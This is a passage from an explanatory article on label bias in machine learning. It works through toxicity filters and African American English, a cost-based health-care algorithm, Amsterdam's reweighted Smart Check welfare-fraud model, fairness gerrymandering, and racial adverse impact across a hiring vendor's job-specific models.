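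One method trains the main model alongside a simple model whose only input is the tweet's estimated dialect. The simple model captures what dialect alone can predict, which pushes the main model to rely on other features. The researchers discard the simple model after training. Other methods keep only a third of the training tweets, chosen to exclude examples that a model might classify by a shortcut. The most successful of these kept the tweets whose labels were hardest for a model to learn.

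For comparison, Zhou and colleagues also changed some of the labels. They used GPT-3, an early large language model, to rewrite tweets from African American English into white-aligned English. If a tweet was labeled toxic but a classifier judged the rewritten version harmless, they changed the label to non-toxic. They relabeled 954 of the 8,260 tweets in African American English that had been labeled toxic, or about 12%.

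The false positive rates below use the original test labels. The other columns come from 12,000 tweets that had no toxicity labels but whose authors had reported their race.

| Training | False positive rate, African American English | White authors' tweets flagged | African American authors' tweets flagged | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 16.84% | 7.24% | 12.61% | 5.37 |
| Debiased against dialect | 16.07% | 7.50% | 12.55% | 5.06 |
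| Random third of the data | 16.67% | 8.28% | 13.24% | 4.96 |
| Hardest third of the data | 13.71% | 6.36% | 11.67% | 5.31 |
| Relabelled data | 12.69% | 6.93% | 10.60% | 3.67 |

Debiased training barely changed either measure, and it narrowed the gap between authors no more than training on a random third of the data. Keeping only the hardest tweets for training reduced false positives in African American English by three points but left the gap between authors almost unchanged. Relabelling reduced false positives the most and narrowed the gap by about a third.

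Relabelling also lowered the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 92.3 to 91.6. Zhou and colleagues point out that the test labels contain the same biases, so a model can score better by reproducing them, as in the example with two dialects. The lower score therefore does not necessarily mean the filter got worse.

The comparison has weaknesses. The rule could only change labels from toxic to non-toxic, and only for tweets in African American English, so it would probably have reduced flags on that dialect even if some changes were wrong. Three of the researchers checked 50 changed labels and agreed with 84% of them on average. The classifier that judged the rewritten tweets was itself trained on biased labels. A text generator may also be biased against a dialect, and Zhou and colleagues strongly advise against using their procedure in a real system. A gap between the two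 groups of authors is evidence of bias only if both groups write toxic tweets about equally often, which the researchers assumed.

### When robust training made a toxicity filter fairer

*Fairness and Robustness in Invariant Learning* (Adragna, Madras and colleagues, 2020) reports a more favourable result, which Makar and D'Amour cite as evidence that robust methods can produce fairer classifiers. Adragna and colleagues used invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which looks for features that predict the label in the same way across several training datasets.

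They built two training sets and a test set from the Civil Comments data. In one experiment, half the comments in each set were toxic, and half of all comments, toxic or not, were about Black people. In the two training sets, 80% and 90% of the toxic comments were about Black people, compared with only 10% in the test set. A filter that treated any mention of Black people as toxic would therefore do well in training and fail badly on the test set.

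Standard training reached 48.2% accuracy on the test set, while IRM reached 58.1%. With IRM, the average gap in error rates between comments about Black people and other comments fell from 49.6 to 29.8 points. For comments about Muslims it fell from 48.8 to 32.5 points, but for comments about mental illness or learning disabilities it barely changed.

This is consistent with the results on dialect, because the bias has a different source. Adragna and colleagues created a misleading correlation by choosing which comments to include, without changing their labels. Its strength differed between the training sets, so IRM could identify it as unreliable. If annotators misjudge African American English throughout a dataset, the link between dialect and the toxic label is stable, and IRM would have no basis for distinguishing it from a genuine sign of toxicity.

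Adragna and colleagues measured accuracy and fairness against the annotators' labels, so their results would not reveal a bias common to all three datasets. Zhou and colleagues also compared how often their models flagged authors of different races, which does not require toxicity labels. Makar and D'Amour's theorem, like Adragna and colleagues' measurements, treats the label as an existing fact that a model tries to recover, such as whether a patient has pneumonia.

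Even where IRM worked, it apparently relied on comment length, a poor substitute for toxicity. Adragna and colleagues suspected this, and when they represented each comment by the average of its word vectors, which removes most information about length, IRM's accuracy fell to 50%, the same as guessing. Using length may be fairer than using identity, but length does not make a comment toxic, and the correlation may not hold on a site with a strict character limit. The researchers also used test-set accuracy to help choose the training settings, so the reported gains may be somewhat overstated.

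### Robust training on mislabelled groups

Recent work suggests that giving a disadvantaged group more weight can be harmful when its labels are biased. In experiments described in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025), changing some of a disadvantaged group's positive training labels to negative harmed fairness considerably more than reducing the amount of data on the group. When 20% of the group's positive labels were wrong, removing the group from the training data altogether made models fairer. Group DRO instead gives more weight to a group with high loss, even if wrong labels are the cause.

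Some robust methods have guarantees for mislabelled data. *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron* (Cao and Li, 2026) studies a single artificial neuron and allows arbitrary errors in the labels. Its algorithm finds a neuron whose worst-group loss is within a constant factor of the best possible. But Cao and Li calculate this loss from the recorded labels, as Hashimoto and colleagues did, so the guarantee does not protect a dialect that annotators consistently misjudge.

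Experiments with noisy labels are also limited as evidence about bias. *Understanding Domain Generalization* (2024) found that group DRO had a clear advantage on a four-group version of CivilComments when no label noise was added. ERM remained competitive with IRM and a similar method even when the labels were noisy. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) addresses spurious correlations and label noise together.

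A common way to find wrong labels is to look for examples with unusually high loss. This can work for random errors, which are hard for a model to predict. Errors that correlate with dialect are much easier to learn, so the mislabelled posts may have low loss and look like good training data.

### A health-care algorithm that predicted cost

The toxicity annotators were labeling the right thing but sometimes got it wrong. A system can be just as unfair when every label is accurate but measures a proxy for the thing that matters. The best-documented case is a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care, which Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*.

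The extra care included dedicated nurses and additional primary-care appointments for patients with complex needs. The algorithm used a patient's insurance claims from one year to predict the total cost of their care in the next. It did not use race. Patients with scores in the top 3% qualified automatically for consideration, and doctors reviewed others above the 55th percentile.

Obermeyer and colleagues obtained the scores and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary-care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups. At the median score, subsequent costs averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. Among the highest-scoring 5%, they averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients.

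Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the threshold for automatic qualification, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Laboratory tests and other measurements also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

This happened because health systems spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. All the patients had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues cite other barriers to care, including transport, work and childcare, as well as doctors' prejudice and patients' mistrust. Low spending therefore often meant unmet need, which the algorithm scored as low risk.

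The researchers simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. The Black share of those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

*AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) describes 46.5% as the result of replacing cost with a closer measure of need. That is true of the simulation, but the simulation used patients' actual health in the year the algorithm was meant to predict, which is information no algorithm would have had in advance.

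When Obermeyer and colleagues trained new models, the change was smaller but still large. They trained three models on two-thirds of the data, changing only the target, and tested them on the rest. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3%.

| Target | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
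| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model captured a substantial share of both the costs and the illness, so a developer could have defended any of them as a reasonable predictor. But the Black share of the top group was nearly twice as large under the last model as under the first.

Cost made some sense as a target, since the programme was partly meant to save money. But Obermeyer and colleagues point out that such programmes work mainly by preventing medical crises, and can increase spending on routine care. Avoidable cost is therefore closer to the programmes' purpose than total cost, and chronic illness may be closer still.

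The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. At the same scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. An experimental target that combined health and cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

Doctors had corrected little of the problem. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with the 18.3% expected if doctors had chosen at random among patients with similar scores.

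### Why robust training on cost would not help

Group DRO with Black and white patients as its groups would minimise the larger of the two groups' errors in predicting cost. As a simplified example, suppose each chronic condition adds $1,800 to a patient's annual cost, and a Black patient costs $1,800 less than a white patient with the same number of conditions. A model that predicts every cost exactly has zero error in both groups, so group DRO cannot improve it. But the model predicts the same cost for a Black patient with five conditions as for a white patient with four.

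In the real algorithm's highest-scoring 5%, Black patients cost about 4% more than white patients, so robust training might have raised their scores slightly by making cost predictions more accurate. That difference is small compared with the 26% difference in chronic conditions at the threshold. Obermeyer and colleagues write that "accurate prediction of costs necessarily means being racially biased on health", so improving the worst group's cost predictions brings a model closer to that bias.

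*WILDS* makes the same distinction. It cites this study as an example of a biased outcome variable, a problem it classes as unrelated to distribution shift.

*WILDS* also describes a dataset for predicting whether a person whom New York police had stopped on suspicion of carrying a weapon actually had one. Among those stopped, Black people were five times less likely than white people to have a weapon. Models performed worst on Black and Hispanic people, although these groups accounted for more than 90% of the stops. Training models specifically on the worst-served groups did not reduce the disparities, probably because the data on those groups were noisier. Officers may have stopped people in those groups on weaker grounds, which would explain the noise.

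Similar problems can arise whenever the labels come from an institution's past decisions, for example, when a welfare office trains a model on its own fraud investigations.

### Detecting label bias

An auditor who has only the recorded labels cannot tell annotator bias from a real difference between groups. One remedy is to have better-informed people relabel a random sample. For toxic language, Zhou and colleagues recommend recruiting speakers of African American English or experts in it. In the example with two dialects, 47% of the toxic labels in dialect A and 15% of those in dialect B are wrong, and 200 posts from each would be enough to reveal the difference clearly. The auditor should also recheck posts labelled harmless, because annotators may miss abuse in one dialect more often than in another.

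Software can help choose which labels to recheck. *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026) estimates how much each training example contributed to a model's mistakes on test data, and treats the most influential examples as possible labelling errors. The method needs trustworthy test labels, because a model's biased predictions look correct when the test labels share the same bias.

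In *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026) instead look for training labels that conflict with a model's confident predictions. Their method can flag possible label bias without clean labels, and it estimates both the direction and the frequency of the errors. Correcting the bias, however, requires correctly identifying which group has the cleaner labels.

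A measure independent of the label offers a stronger test where one exists. Obermeyer and colleagues could compare cost with blood tests, which measure illness independently of spending. Their other measure, the number of active chronic conditions, is less independent, because a doctor has to diagnose a condition before it enters the records. Black patients had fewer outpatient visits than white patients, so the records may have missed more of their illnesses. In that case, the true difference in health would be larger than reported. Toxicity has no comparable measure, although commenters' self-reported race gave Zhou and colleagues a partial check.

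When neither new labels nor outside outcomes are available, an auditor can test how much label bias would overturn a conclusion. Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus recommend this sensitivity analysis in a 2020 article that Stoyanovich and Wood reprint in *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*. In their example, researchers who cannot measure racism among jurors simulate different levels of it, including the worst case, and see how their estimates change. A developer could flip a growing share of one group's labels, as in the 2025 experiments, and retrain the model after each increase.

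Suppose an auditor knows that the filter that matches every label removes 2% of harmless posts in dialect B, but does not know how many labels are wrong in dialect A. If all 190 toxic labels in dialect A are right, the filter removes no harmless posts there. If about 9% of them are wrong, it removes 17 of 827 harmless posts, or about 2%. The claim that the filter treats dialect A no worse than dialect B therefore requires evidence that fewer than about 9% of the toxic labels in dialect A are wrong.

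## Amsterdam's reweighted welfare-fraud model

Amsterdam's welfare department trained a model called Smart Check to pick out benefit applications that needed a closer look. The training data came from the department's own past investigations, which the city knew might reflect old prejudices. The city tested the model for bias, reweighted the training data to remove the bias it found, and abandoned the project after a live pilot showed bias against different groups.

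*Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, notes that there are few independent evaluations of AI that governments use. Amsterdam, however, released Smart Check's code. Because privacy law barred the city from sharing applicants' records, it ran journalists' tests on them itself. The main source for the results is *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, by Lighthouse Reports, a newsroom that had already investigated welfare algorithms elsewhere in Europe.

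### A model trained on past investigations

Dutch officials had reason to be careful. The national government had used an algorithm to look for childcare-benefit fraud and wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The cabinet resigned over the scandal in 2021.

In Amsterdam, caseworkers read each welfare application and sent suspicious ones to investigators, who could demand bank records, summon applicants and visit homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing, according to a city official interviewed for Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint report by Lighthouse, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw. The city hoped a model would flag fewer people and be right more often.

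Smart Check calculated a risk score from 15 features, such as an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses, and flagged every application that scored above 0.56. According to the official description, *Researchworthiness* in the Algorithm Register, one employee was to check whether a flagged application needed investigating, a second was to investigate it and a third was to make the final decision.

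The features did not include gender, nationality or age. The City of Amsterdam's own guidance, *The Fairness Handbook* (2022), warns that leaving out sensitive features often fails to remove bias, because other features, such as postcode, can stand in for them.

The training data came from about 3,400 past investigations, each labelled for whether the application was "investigation-worthy". The city admitted that this judgement was partly subjective. The data also covered only people already selected for investigation. More than half of the training examples were labelled investigation-worthy, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of beneficiaries overall.

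The city chose to measure fairness by the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged. If 100 women and 100 men apply and the model wrongly flags 10 of each, it meets the criterion. The city reasoned that needless investigations are a burden that groups should bear equally. The measure is also practical because it requires the true outcome only for people the model flags, while calculating a false positive rate or accuracy also requires outcomes for everyone else.

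### The direction of bias depends on the measure

Lighthouse Reports published the first four rows below for the first version of the model. The accuracy figures follow from them. "Sound" applications are those labeled as not warranting investigation.

| Measure | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 17.68% | 13.70% |
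| Wrongly flagged, as a share of people with sound applications (false positive rate) | 43.88% | 25.86% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 33.33% | 39.60% |
| Accuracy | 58.0% | 60.2% |

The first three measures show bias against non-Dutch applicants, who were more likely to be flagged and more likely to be flagged wrongly. The fourth, predictive parity, shows the opposite bias, because a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be wrong. A city that considered only predictive parity would have concluded that the model was too hard on Dutch people.

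Both conclusions can be true because the share of investigation-worthy applications differs between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. Wrongly flagged people made up 17.68% of all non-Dutch applicants and 43.88% of those with sound applications, so about 40% of non-Dutch applications were sound and 60% were investigation-worthy. The same calculation for Dutch applicants gives an investigation-worthy share of about 47%. These shares depend on the city's subjective labels, so they may not be the true rates of error or fraud.

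Worst-group accuracy by nationality would have revealed almost no problem. Accuracy differs by about two percentage points between the groups, while the false positive rates differ by 18. The model wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often but missed more applications from Dutch people that warranted investigation, so the groups' overall accuracy is similar.

Splitting each group by label reveals the difference, but it also makes Dutch applicants look like the worst-served group. The model correctly flagged only 44.4% of investigation-worthy Dutch applications, the lowest accuracy of the four cells. The next lowest was 56.1%, for sound applications from non-Dutch applicants. Accuracy counts errors in these two cells equally, but they affect applicants differently. Flagging a sound application subjects someone to a needless investigation, while missing an investigation-worthy one spares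 the applicant an investigation but may leave them with a debt to repay later.

The city's criterion has a weakness of its own. The share of group g that the model wrongly flags is

$$\text{wrongly flagged share}_g=(1-p_g)\,\mathrm{FPR}_g$$

where p_g is the group's base rate. Suppose the city had achieved a share of exactly 15% in both groups. With the base rates above, the false positive rate would still have been about 37% for non-Dutch applicants and 28% for Dutch ones. The criterion spreads wrong flags evenly over whole groups, but a non-Dutch person with a sound application would remain more likely to get one.

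### How the city reweighted its data

The city tested the first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff re-examined the applications it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch citizenship were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. The model also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women.

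The team responded by changing how much each past investigation counted in training, based on the applicant's nationality and the application's label. It gave investigation-worthy applications more weight if the applicant had a Western nationality and less if not, and did the reverse for sound applications.

A common rule for choosing such weights is

$$w_{g,y}=\frac{P(g)\,P(y)}{P(g,y)}$$

where P(g) is the group's share of the data, P(y) is the label's share, and P(g, y) is the share of their cell. Suppose the records cover 1,000 people with Western nationalities, of whom 400 were investigation-worthy, and 1,000 with non-Western nationalities, of whom 600 were.

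| | Investigation-worthy | Sound |
|---|---|---|
| Western nationality | 400 × 1.25 = 500 | 600 × 0.83 = 500 |
| Non-Western nationality | 600 × 0.83 = 500 | 400 × 1.25 = 500 |

In the weighted data, half of each group's applications are investigation-worthy, so nationality no longer helps predict the label. Features that were useful only because they correlated with nationality no longer help either, unlike those that separate sound from investigation-worthy applications within each group.

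This kind of reweighting differs from group DRO because it fixes the weights before training, based on the number of people in each cell, whereas group DRO adjusts them during training. The methods are still closely related, since Słowik and Bottou showed that group DRO nearly amounts to ordinary training on some weighted mixture of the groups. In this case, group DRO might have increased the weight of similar cells. The first model's two least accurate cells were Dutch applications that warranted investigation and non-Dutch applications that did not, and the city increased the weight of the corresponding cells for Western and non-Western nationality. Neither method would correct a caseworker's unfair judgement.

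Reweighting made the shares of people wrongly flagged almost equal for Western and non-Western nationalities, which was the measure the city cared about. Internal tests suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. The city did not try to correct any other difference, and the bias against men remained.

The first model had a higher false positive rate for full-time parents than for people without children, and reweighting widened the gap. The city had not checked results for parents, so the journalists found this only later. They did not establish the cause. Many of the investigation-worthy applicants with Western nationalities may have been parents, in which case giving those records more weight would strengthen any link between the features of a parent's application and a flag.

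### The live pilot

The city ran the pilot in 2023, and the model scored nearly 1,600 real applications. Sources differ on the months: Lighthouse Reports gives June to August, the city's project page on Openresearch.amsterdam gives April to August, and the Algorithm Register gives April to July.

This time Smart Check wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. Both differences had reversed since the tests of the first model. Smart Check also increased the number of investigations, which it was supposed to reduce, and the applications it flagged were hardly more likely to merit investigation than those caseworkers flagged.

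The city's account is more favourable. According to Openresearch.amsterdam, the final evaluation found that the model seemed to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, while the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The two accounts conflict on performance but not on bias, because a difference can appear in the results even when there is too little data to know whether it would persist. The Pulitzer Center article also describes caseworkers reviewing the same applications in parallel, whereas Lighthouse Reports states that the model had fully replaced their screening. Without parallel review, the city could compare the model only with caseworkers' results from an earlier period.

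The project's managers wanted about another year of testing. Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, announced in late November 2023 that he was stopping the pilot, and the council agreed the following April.

### What could explain the reversal

Nobody has established why the bias changed direction. The journalists and the city have shown only that the differences appeared, and the earlier figures are somewhat uncertain because the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own results. Several explanations are plausible, but some fit what happened better than others.

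The threshold of 0.56 may have been too low, because cases worth investigating were far more common in the training data than among ordinary applications. Lighthouse Reports considers this likely and notes that the city could have raised the threshold. A low threshold is a good explanation for the number of flags, but it does not by itself explain why wrong flags shifted towards Dutch applicants.

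The lower base rate in live applications does not explain the direction either, at least on its own. In the earlier example, a model with equal wrongly flagged shares of 15% had false positive rates of about 37% for non-Dutch applicants and 28% for Dutch ones. If only 10% of live applications in each group were investigation-worthy, the model would wrongly flag about 33% of all non-Dutch applicants and 25% of Dutch ones, so the bias would return in its old direction. For the model to be biased against Dutch applicants instead, the groups' base rates would have to be very different or the false positive rates would have to change.

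They could have changed if the applicants did. The pilot took place more than a year after the applications in the earlier test, and a shift in, say, Dutch applicants' assets or housing could have pushed more of them over the threshold. This would be distribution shift within the cells, and neither fixed weights nor group DRO over the same cells guarantees protection against it.

Chance may also have contributed to the difference. If the pilot included 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, a difference at least that large in either direction would occur about one time in six even if the model treated the sexes identically. If the rates were 20% and 24.4%, also a 22% relative difference, a gap at least that large would occur only about one time in thirty.

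Finally, staff judged which flags were wrong. If they were quicker to clear Dutch applicants and women, more of the flags on those groups would count as wrong, whatever the applications contained. The pilot's results do resemble the caseworkers' own pattern of wrong flags. But this theory would also have to explain why staff who re-examined the first model's flags found the opposite pattern.

### Whether improving one criterion must worsen another

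Reweighting narrowed the gap in false positive rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants but widened the gap in the share of flags that were wrong. When base rates differ and predictions are imperfect, the impossibility result rules out satisfying all the fairness criteria exactly, but it does not rule out shrinking several gaps together. Lighthouse Reports overstates the result by presenting the trade-off as a mathematical necessity and comparing it to a game of whack-a-mole, in which reducing bias on one definition always increases it on another.

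The first model's figures provide a counterexample. If the city had withdrawn a random fifth of the flags on non-Dutch applicants, three of the gaps would have shrunk and the fourth would have stayed the same. If the model had also identified half of the Dutch applications that merited investigation, instead of 44.4%, without adding any wrong flags, all four gaps would have been smaller than at the start.

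| Gap between the groups, in points | First model | A fifth of non-Dutch flags withdrawn | Better detection among Dutch applicants as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18.5 | 7.9 | 5.2 |
| Wrongly flagged, share of whole group | 4.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| False positive rate | 18.0 | 9.2 | 9.2 |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 6.3 | 6.3 | 3.5 |

Withdrawing flags at random is a poor policy because it discards correct flags along with wrong ones, and treating applicants differently by nationality would raise legal problems. But the example shows that the trade-off in Amsterdam came from the specific change the city made, and that a different change, especially one that improved the predictions, could have had a better result.

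The conflict is also smaller if a city accepts small differences between groups. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) found many models that approximately satisfy several criteria on five real datasets. With base rates of 60% and 47%, for example, a model could have true positive rates of 57.5% and 62.5% and false positive rates of 22.5% and 17.5%. About 79% of its flags would be right in the first group and 76% in the second, so no gap would exceed five points. A model would have to be considerably more accurate than Smart Check to achieve this. Bell and colleagues stress that the acceptable margin depends on the use. Five extra needless investigations per 100 people may be too many when each can involve a home visit.

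### Intersecting groups and fairness gerrymandering

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had objected before the pilot began. In a letter to officials, he argued that reweighting by nationality might reduce bias against migrants as a whole while leaving the model unfair to migrant women, and that correcting this could still leave it unfair to migrant women in certain postcodes, and so on.

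His objection describes a known problem. Suppose 400 people have sound applications, with 100 in each combination of sex and migration background, and a model wrongly flags the following number of people in each group.

| | Women | Men | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Migration background | 30 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 40 of 200 |
| No migration background | 10 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 40 of 200 |
| Total | 40 of 200 | 40 of 200 | 80 of 400 |

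The false positive rate is 20% for women, men, people with a migration background and people without one. Checking each attribute separately would show no difference, although the model wrongly flags women with a migration background three times as often as men with one. In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) named this problem after the practice of drawing electoral districts to produce a desired result, though a model can have this pattern without anyone intending it.

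*An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2018) reports on models trained on four datasets, covering crime, law school, school performance and income. Models that equalised false positive rates for each attribute separately often remained unfair to groups defined by combinations of attributes. The researchers could usually reduce this unfairness with a modest loss of accuracy, but they measured both on the training data.

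Checking every conceivable group is not the answer. Any imperfect model is unfair to the group made up of exactly the people it misclassified, so a developer has to limit the check to groups with a meaningful definition. Kearns and colleagues consider groups that a simple rule can define from protected attributes, and require that for every such group g,

$$\Pr[\,g(x)=1,\;y=0\,]\times\big|\mathrm{FPR}-\mathrm{FPR}_g\big|\le\gamma$$

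The first factor is the share of all people who belong to the group and have a true label of "no", here meaning a sound application. The second is the difference between the group's false positive rate and the overall one, and γ is the tolerance. If the 400 people in the table are half of all applicants, migrant women with sound applications are 12.5% of applicants. Their false positive rate is 10 points above the overall rate, so the product is 1.25 points. For a group of only eight such people, the product would be 0.8 points even if the model wrongly flagged all of them. The definition therefore allows severe unfairness to very small groups, partly because nobody can measure their error rates reliably.

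Training a model under this rule alternates between two programs, much as in group DRO. One searches for the group with the largest violation, and the other retrains the model on reweighted data to reduce the violations found so far. The search is harder because, in the worst case, no efficient method can be expected to find the most unfairly treated group, although ordinary learning algorithms often find it in practice.

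Amsterdam's larger obstacle would have been a shortage of data. The journalists' tests covered two sexes, four age bands, three types of citizenship (Dutch, other Western and non-Western) and three types of parenthood (none, part-time and full-time), which make 72 combinations. The pilot had about 22 applications for each, on average, so one more wrong flag would change the share of a typical group wrongly flagged by four to five percentage points. De Zwart was right that such biases would be hard to detect, and adding postcodes would make it harder still.

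### The caseworkers who took over again

When the pilot ended, caseworkers went back to screening every application. The city had also tested the caseworkers' decisions for bias, which governments rarely do before introducing a model, and found that caseworkers wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, argues that by stopping the project, the city chose to return to another biased process. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on ethical AI, asks why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff, whose biases the city had made no systematic attempt to correct.

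This is a strong reply to anyone who rejects the model only because it was biased, but a weaker one to de Zwart, who also doubted that the city needed the model. In his advice to the council in November 2023, he argued that the city had not shown enough benefit to justify the risk of automating unequal treatment. The Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and advocates, had made a similar point the year before, saying that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Amnesty International wants a ban on all risk-profiling algorithms in government (Van Trigt, 2026).

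The bias among Amsterdam's caseworkers also does not indicate what human staff do elsewhere. At the UWV, the national agency for employee benefits, an internal analysis divided 1,682 fraud files by surname. Gore-Langton (2026) reports in *Minister seeks inquiry into benefit fines for non-Dutch surnames* that, in the region that includes Amsterdam, people with non-Dutch surnames made up 44% of the files but received 74% of the fines. They received about 3.6 times as many fines per person as people with Dutch surnames. The analysis does not prove discrimination, because the cases may have differed in seriousness, and the agency never did the further research the analysts recommended. Its board had held the results since the previous December, and the public learned of them only through the press.

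Measuring caseworkers' bias requires outcomes for people they would not have suspected. In a letter to the council, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, Groot Wassink concedes that the city cannot prevent bias among its staff, because everyone has biases. He announces a trial that adds random checks to those prompted by suspicion. If errors turn up equally often in random checks of Dutch and non-Dutch recipients, but caseworkers select one group much more often, the city will have evidence of biased selection that records of past investigations could not have provided.

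## Racial gaps in a hiring vendor's algorithms

A hiring software vendor may run hundreds of models for different jobs, whereas Amsterdam ran one model for one kind of decision. Whether the vendor's models look biased can depend on whether an auditor examines each job separately or combines the results for all jobs.

In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) analysed 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people for 1,746 positions between December 2018 and December 2022. All 156 employers screened applicants with models from pymetrics, a company that scores people on how they play short online games. The models recommended about 58% of applicants, and the rest had little chance of a human reading their application. Taken together, these recommendations passed the usual US test for racial disparities, but the models for dozens of individual positions failed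 it.

### The four-fifths rule

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits deliberate discrimination by employers. It can also prohibit a neutral-looking procedure that puts one group at a disadvantage. To identify procedures that need scrutiny, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces the law, compares selection rates using the impact ratio:

$$r_g=\frac{s_g}{s_{\max}}$$

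Here s_g is the share of applicants from group g whom the procedure selects, and s_max is the highest such share among all groups. A ratio s_g/s_max below 0.8 fails the four-fifths rule.

A low ratio can arise by chance when few people apply, so Bommasani and colleagues also required a statistically significant difference:

$$z=\frac{s_{\max}-s_g}{E}\ge 1.96,\qquad E^2=\bar s\,(1-\bar s)\,\frac{n_g+n_{\max}}{n_g\,n_{\max}}$$

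E is the standard error, roughly the gap that chance alone would typically produce. The two n values are the numbers of applicants in the two groups, and s̄ is the selection rate for both groups combined. If the procedure treated the groups alike, a gap this large in either direction would occur about one time in twenty. A position shows adverse impact if it fails both tests.

The four-fifths rule is a looser version of demographic parity, which requires a ratio of 1. It doesn't depend on whether the people selected could do the job, so worst-group accuracy cannot show whether a model passes. When base rates differ, even a perfectly accurate model can fail. If 50% of white applicants and 35% of Black applicants would do a job well, selecting exactly those people gives a ratio of 0.7.

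Passing the rule does not mean the gap is small. A model that recommends 90% of white applicants and 75% of Black applicants would pass with a ratio of 0.83, even though it rejects Black applicants two and a half times as often as white applicants.

### How pooling hides gaps between jobs

Suppose 100 Black and 100 white people apply for each of two jobs.

| | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Lower rate divided by higher rate |
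|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.67 |
| Finance job | 20 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.50 |
| Both jobs | 80 of 200 | 80 of 200 | 1.00 |

The warehouse model has an adverse impact on white applicants (z = 2.8), and the finance model has one on Black applicants (z = 3.1). Both differences are statistically significant. The combined figures show no difference, but the extra warehouse recommendations do not help a Black applicant who wants the finance job.

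The real data show a similar effect. The pooled rates below cover all positions, while the other columns cover only those with enough applicants from the group to test.

| Group | Pooled recommendation rate | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact against the group | Share of the group's applications sent to those positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 47 (5.32%) | 14.74% |
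| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 82 (10.62%) | 25.87% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 748 | 6 (0.80%) | 1.56% |
| White | 58.3% | 877 | 4 (0.46%) | 0.82% |

The pooled impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.90, which is above the threshold. But 39,986 of their applications, or 25.87%, went to positions with adverse impact against them, and 30.70% of Black applicants applied to at least one such position. Stanford HAI's summary of the research, *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, gives the 25.87% figure as 26% of Black applicants, but in the paper it is a share of applications.

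In the positions with adverse impact, another 11,513 applications from Black applicants would have been recommended if the models had recommended them at the same rate as those from the most-selected group. This implies an average gap of about 29 percentage points. The extra recommendations would also have raised the pooled rate for Black applicants to about 60%, slightly above the rate for white applicants, so results in the remaining positions offset part of the gap.

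Complete reversals like the one between the warehouse and finance jobs seem to have been rare, since only four positions showed adverse impact against white applicants. More often, a large gap in one position was averaged with small gaps in many others. Pooling could hide adverse impact even within an occupation. In computing and mathematical jobs, the combined ratio for Black applicants was 0.809, just high enough to pass, but eight of the 48 positions tested showed adverse impact.

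Testing hundreds of positions produces some false alarms. Bommasani and colleagues used a standard correction that limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged positions to 5%. Without it, they would have flagged 136 positions for adverse impact against Black applicants instead of 82. The larger number may still matter, because the EEOC can investigate a single employer without testing hundreds of others.

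Missing data could hide further cases. About 62% of applicants did not report belonging to any of the four racial groups, and 974 of the 1,746 positions had too little data on Black applicants to test.

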